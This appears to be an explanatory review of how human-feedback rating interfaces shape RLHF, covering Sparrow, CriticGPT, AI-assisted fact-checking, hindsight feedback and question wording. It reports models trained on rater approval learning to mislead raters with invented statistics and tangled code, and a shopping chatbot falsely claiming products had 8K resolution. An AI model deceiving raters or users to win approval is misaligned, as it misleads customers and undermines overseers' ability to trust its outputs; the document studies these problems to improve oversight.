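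The reading model had learned to invent statistics and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled code, so students relied on tests instead of following the logic. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

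Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers instead of raters' approval. Those models got better at the tasks and misled raters far less often, which is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment used models that are small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and set strict time limits. It isn't clear that more time would help, because the people whose judgments trained the first reading reward had no time limit. For the programming reward, Wen and colleagues did not use ratings. They had noticed that students usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest official tests. This reward agreed with the students' verdicts nearly as well as the students agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

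The pay scheme also discouraged students from admitting doubt. A student earned $2 for answering "50% confident". Claiming complete confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, so a student who was guessing would average $5 by claiming to be sure. The raters' stated confidence is therefore hard to interpret. The pay scheme can't explain why they did worse after RLHF, because it was the same for both models.

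### Judging one rule at a time

A persuasive response can sway raters more easily when the question they are asked is vague. DeepMind asked narrower questions when it trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes the 23 rules Sparrow was given, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". A rater received one rule, tried to make the model break it, and recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best response in ordinary conversations. DeepMind trained one reward model to predict rule violations and others to predict the raters' preferences.

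To find out whether narrow questions helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. Raters tried to make it break a specific rule in about half of them, and a general rule against harmful statements in the rest. Other raters then judged every conversation against both kinds of rule, with two people answering each question. They agreed more about whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, read like Cohen's kappa) than about whether it had been harmful in general (0.37).

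Glaese and colleagues also trained two classifiers on 70% of the conversations that targeted specific rules. One checked each rule in turn, and the other made a single judgment of whether a conversation was unsafe. Given a random pair of conversations, one with a violation and one without, the first classifier would correctly identify the violation 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The classifiers also differed in how they were built, so the rules may not explain the whole gap, and the rise in human agreement is clearer evidence of the rules' effect.

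Specific rules don't cover harms that the people who wrote them didn't anticipate. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where people tried to make a model break the general rule, they found harms that none of the specific rules covered, so a platform needs to ask raters about both the general rule and the specific ones.

It also has to combine the answers sensibly. When Sparrow chose among several candidate responses, it used the score

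$$\text{score} = \sigma(r-\bar r)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where $r$ is the response's preference score, $\bar r$ is an average preference score, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the response follows rule $i$. Suppose a dull response has a first factor of 0.80 and certainly follows all 23 rules, so it scores 0.80. A more appealing response has a first factor of 0.90 but only a 10% chance of following one of the rules. The second factor is 0.1 to the power 1/23, or about 0.905, and the total is 0.81. The response that almost certainly breaks a rule wins, because the formula spreads one violation over 23 rules. A developer could avoid this by rejecting any response that probably breaks a serious rule, however much people like it.

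Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so. It did badly on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect raters from upsetting material. Many of the people who chose the best responses had also never worked on the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without noticing. Rules about single statements can't prevent a pattern across many statements. For example, a chatbot that never insults women scientists could still rarely mention them. Reinforcement learning also made some measures of stereotyping worse.

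Newer work still uses this idea. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's raters answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contained incorrect information or left out something important, but NVIDIA didn't release the answers. *RLBFF* (2025) describes getting some of these answers from NVIDIA to test reward models, and keeping only those on which all three raters agreed. This removes many errors, but also the hard cases. Rubrics extend the approach by giving each prompt its own criteria. Coyne also proposed using different raters for different questions, but didn't test this.

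### Critiques that raters can read

A rater who would miss an error may still recognize it when it is pointed out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out bugs in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

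Reviewers working without help, who typically had five years of Python experience, took about 50 minutes per program. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for errors ChatGPT had made naturally, and more than 80% of the time for deliberately hidden bugs. However, CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques produced fuller critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT's own.

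The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the response with access to the critique. These reviewers found a fault that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second rater checked "flawless" responses without critiques.

Those percentages cover different sets of responses, because the 24% is a share of only the responses that CriticGPT had flagged. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all responses, reviewing those would find faults in 6% of the total, no more than reviewing every response without critiques. CriticGPT would still be useful, because people would have to read only a quarter as many responses.

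McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the corrected ratings produce a better model, because they considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but acknowledged that a critic might introduce consistent errors. Such errors are a serious risk for RLHF because a reward model will learn them, whereas it can average out scattered mistakes.

### When help makes raters worse

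Later studies suggest that the benefit depends on what the AI shows. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested ten forms of help with deciding whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They used its most common verdict as its answer and the share of attempts that gave that verdict as its confidence.

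The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right about 71.3% and the AI about 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

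Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Showing them its explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. As raters gained practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made raters less accurate. An AI assistant added to a platform therefore needs retesting as raters gain practice.

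Shi and colleagues extended this work in October 2026 to a wider set of safety tasks, including spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. When raters worked without help, the most common answer among three of them was right 62.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to trust could be right 78.0% of the time.

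In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet with short reasons, in random order and without its confidence. Their overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but this small change combined two large ones. Where Sonnet was right, the raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Where Sonnet was wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, or 16.1 points. Weighting each change by its share of the items gives

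$$0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1 \approx 4.8 - 5.6 = -0.8 \text{ points}.$$

In another version, Gemini divided each task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but raters' accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong, where human oversight is most useful, fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own.

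Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so the results don't prove that the help caused the decline. The assistants also worked without web search, even on two datasets where the models used for comparison could search. Dividing work by confidence had succeeded earlier, but it didn't here. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for choosing between human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

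Both studies still suggest that raters should see evidence before a verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide first. PrivacyAlign's raters work in that order, but nobody has tested whether that order would have preserved the corrections that Shi and colleagues' raters stopped making. Any platform that offers AI help should at least report raters' accuracy separately for the items its assistant gets wrong.

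### Rating after the outcome

Raters can't catch an error that shows only after the user acts, however carefully they read. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested the effect of collecting ratings later.

The main experiment used a shopping chatbot. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them before deciding whether to buy. With ordinary feedback, the customer rates the chat immediately after deciding, while with hindsight feedback the customer first learns whether the purchase met the requirement. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the training comparisons, 10,000 for each kind of shop or service. One chatbot trained on ordinary feedback learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none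 did, whereas the one trained on hindsight feedback admitted that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way, across ten shopping scenarios. They scored each decision as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8. They measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

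| Result with human users | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

A company that collected only the first rating would see no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, and might release the worse one.

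Waiting for real outcomes is slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating them. They argue that the simulation needn't be perfect, because what the chatbot tells the customer doesn't change the simulated product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. That removes one incentive to mislead, but a simulator that is consistently wrong about what happens to people would still train the model to give bad advice.

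The human study is convincing evidence for shopping, where a product either has a feature or doesn't and the buyer can find out at once. It is weaker evidence for career changes or medical decisions, where the results may take years to judge and have many other causes. Because a model supplied the training feedback, nobody has yet shown how well the method works with human raters who see simulated outcomes.

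### How the question changes the answer

An interface can change the preferences people state without changing what they want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid. They taught players the point values, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

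People can judge which of two paths is better by at least two standards. They can compare the points earned in the segment shown, or they can compare the quality of the decisions and the position the vehicle ends up in. These standards can favor different paths. Winning the lottery is better than losing, for example, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. Most RLHF methods assume that people compare the points.

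In one experiment, researchers asked different groups of nine people different questions. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" led people to judge slightly but significantly more by points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked another group which path they would prefer to start with. They wanted people to consider points and expected future gains together, but the only significant shift was toward judging by the quality of the decisions, so designers evidently can't assume that a question works as they intend.

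Training people had a stronger effect. Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two measures, practiced with feedback and then rated paths. Both groups followed their measure much more closely than an untrained group did. When the researchers moved trained people to a different game, only the training on points carried over. They suspect that calculating the quality of decisions tired people out.

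Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted reward models to the answers. The reward models usually improved when people's answers matched the assumption behind the method, but they got worse after training on points in the original game. A closer match between ratings and a formula therefore does not guarantee a better result. Designers who train raters to answer according to the formula could also lose evidence that it is wrong.

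None of this involved text, and the groups were very small. The researchers point out that the distinction matters less for a single chatbot response than for a long series of actions. It could matter a great deal for AI agents. Suppose one agent deletes files without a backup and nothing goes wrong, while another makes a backup first and finishes later. A rater who looks only at results may choose the first agent, even though the second made the better decision. A developer who wants careful agents should probably ask raters about the decisions, but an experiment with real agents is needed to confirm that the wording makes a difference.

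*DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that splits long responses into separate claims for raters to compare. It can show the most relevant claims first and link similar ones across the two responses. Some of the tests used language models to simulate raters, and those tests are weak evidence of how tired or hurried people would use the interface.

### Should someone else judge the response?

Prompt writers may enjoy being agreed with, so whether they should also judge the responses is still an open question. Lambert credits OpenAI cofounder John Schulman with inspiring the question.

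The closest evidence on whether raters favor responses that flatter them comes from CriticGPT, though it shows a different bias, toward their own writing. Contractors who had hidden a bug also wrote a description of it, which the researchers used as a reference critique. These contractors tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did. For their evaluations, McAleese and colleagues made sure that nobody rated their own critique.

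Sparrow's preference raters often judged conversations they hadn't written, because a model also wrote the user's side. InstructGPT's raters judged responses to customers' prompts. Neither project compared the raters' judgments with those of the people who wrote the prompts, so the projects show only that it is workable to have people rate responses to prompts they didn't write.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether people who write prompts favor agreeable responses more than independent raters do. Participants would write prompts that state an opinion, and researchers would pair a response that agrees with one that politely corrects a mistake. The prompt writers and independent raters would then judge the same pairs. If the writers chose the agreeable response more often, having different people write prompts and rate responses would reduce one source of sycophancy. Measuring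 the size of that reduction would require training a reward model on each set of judgments.

Lambert notes that long conversations become awkward if the person typing can't also choose between responses, since someone has to pick one before the chat can continue. One compromise is to let the person typing choose which response continues the conversation and add a note on what they wanted, while someone else makes the judgment used for training.

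### The remaining design choices

Researchers have let raters express doubt but have seldom used the answers. Jain and colleagues included a "Can't confidently assess" button, asked raters to avoid it, and counted its use as an error. Glaese and colleagues dropped "unsure" ratings from their results, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded "can't tell". Yet a convincing error could get through in just those responses that many raters can't assess. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about answers that don't reflect a real preference, and forcing a choice adds to them. A platform could instead send items that raters can't assess to a specialist or allow more time for them.

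Jain and colleagues' raters completed about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. At $40 an hour, each judgment would cost $1.60, compared with $6.67 for a ten-minute judgment and $33 for a 50-minute code review. Developers could reserve the longest reviews for responses where a mistake would do the most damage. However, nobody has published an experiment that varies only the time raters are allowed and then compares the trained models.

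The evidence for recording raters' reasons is somewhat better. HelpSteer2 and PrivacyAlign had mixed results, but McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about critiques when they could see an earlier description of the bug. A stored reason can therefore help later raters even if it isn't used for training.

Outsiders can't tell whether a model's habits come from careless raters or from raters following instructions unless they can read the instructions the developer gave. DeepMind published Sparrow's rules and images of its rating tasks, so even a large lab can release this material.

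The table compares these choices with common commercial practice. "No direct test" means no published experiment seems to have compared the two options on language-model ratings.

| Design choice | Common commercial practice | Alternative | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raters judge | One overall preference | A separate judgment for each rule | Sparrow's raters agreed more (0.53 against 0.37) | More questions, and rules that miss new harms |
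| AI critiques | Raters find errors themselves | A model points out possible errors | CriticGPT helped people find more bugs; effect on the trained model untested | Invented errors |
| Other AI help | Varies, with some bans on chatbots | Evidence without a verdict | Accuracy of 91.3% against 89.3% in fact-checking, fading with practice | Repeated testing of the assistant |
| When raters judge | Straight after reading | After a real or simulated outcome | Regret of 23% against 64% in a shopping study; a model supplied the training feedback | Delay, or a reliable simulator |
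| Wording and rater training | A general question with written guidelines | A question matched to the purpose, with practice | Small studies of a grid game; **no direct test** on text | Training time and fatigue |
| Who judges | Often the prompt's author | Someone else | **No direct test** | A second reader, and awkward long chats |
| Time per item | Often short, sometimes with a limit | More time for difficult or risky items | **No direct test** | $6.67 for ten minutes at $40 an hour |
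| Doubt | A forced choice or a tie | "I cannot tell", stored and followed up | **No direct test** | Fewer usable ratings, and some avoidance of hard items |
| Reasons | Optional, and seldom used in training | Stored with every judgment | Mixed results in training; better agreement among later raters | Writing time, and a temptation to use chatbots |
| Outside access to instructions | Confidential | Published with dates and versions | **No direct test** | Competitors learn the developer's priorities |
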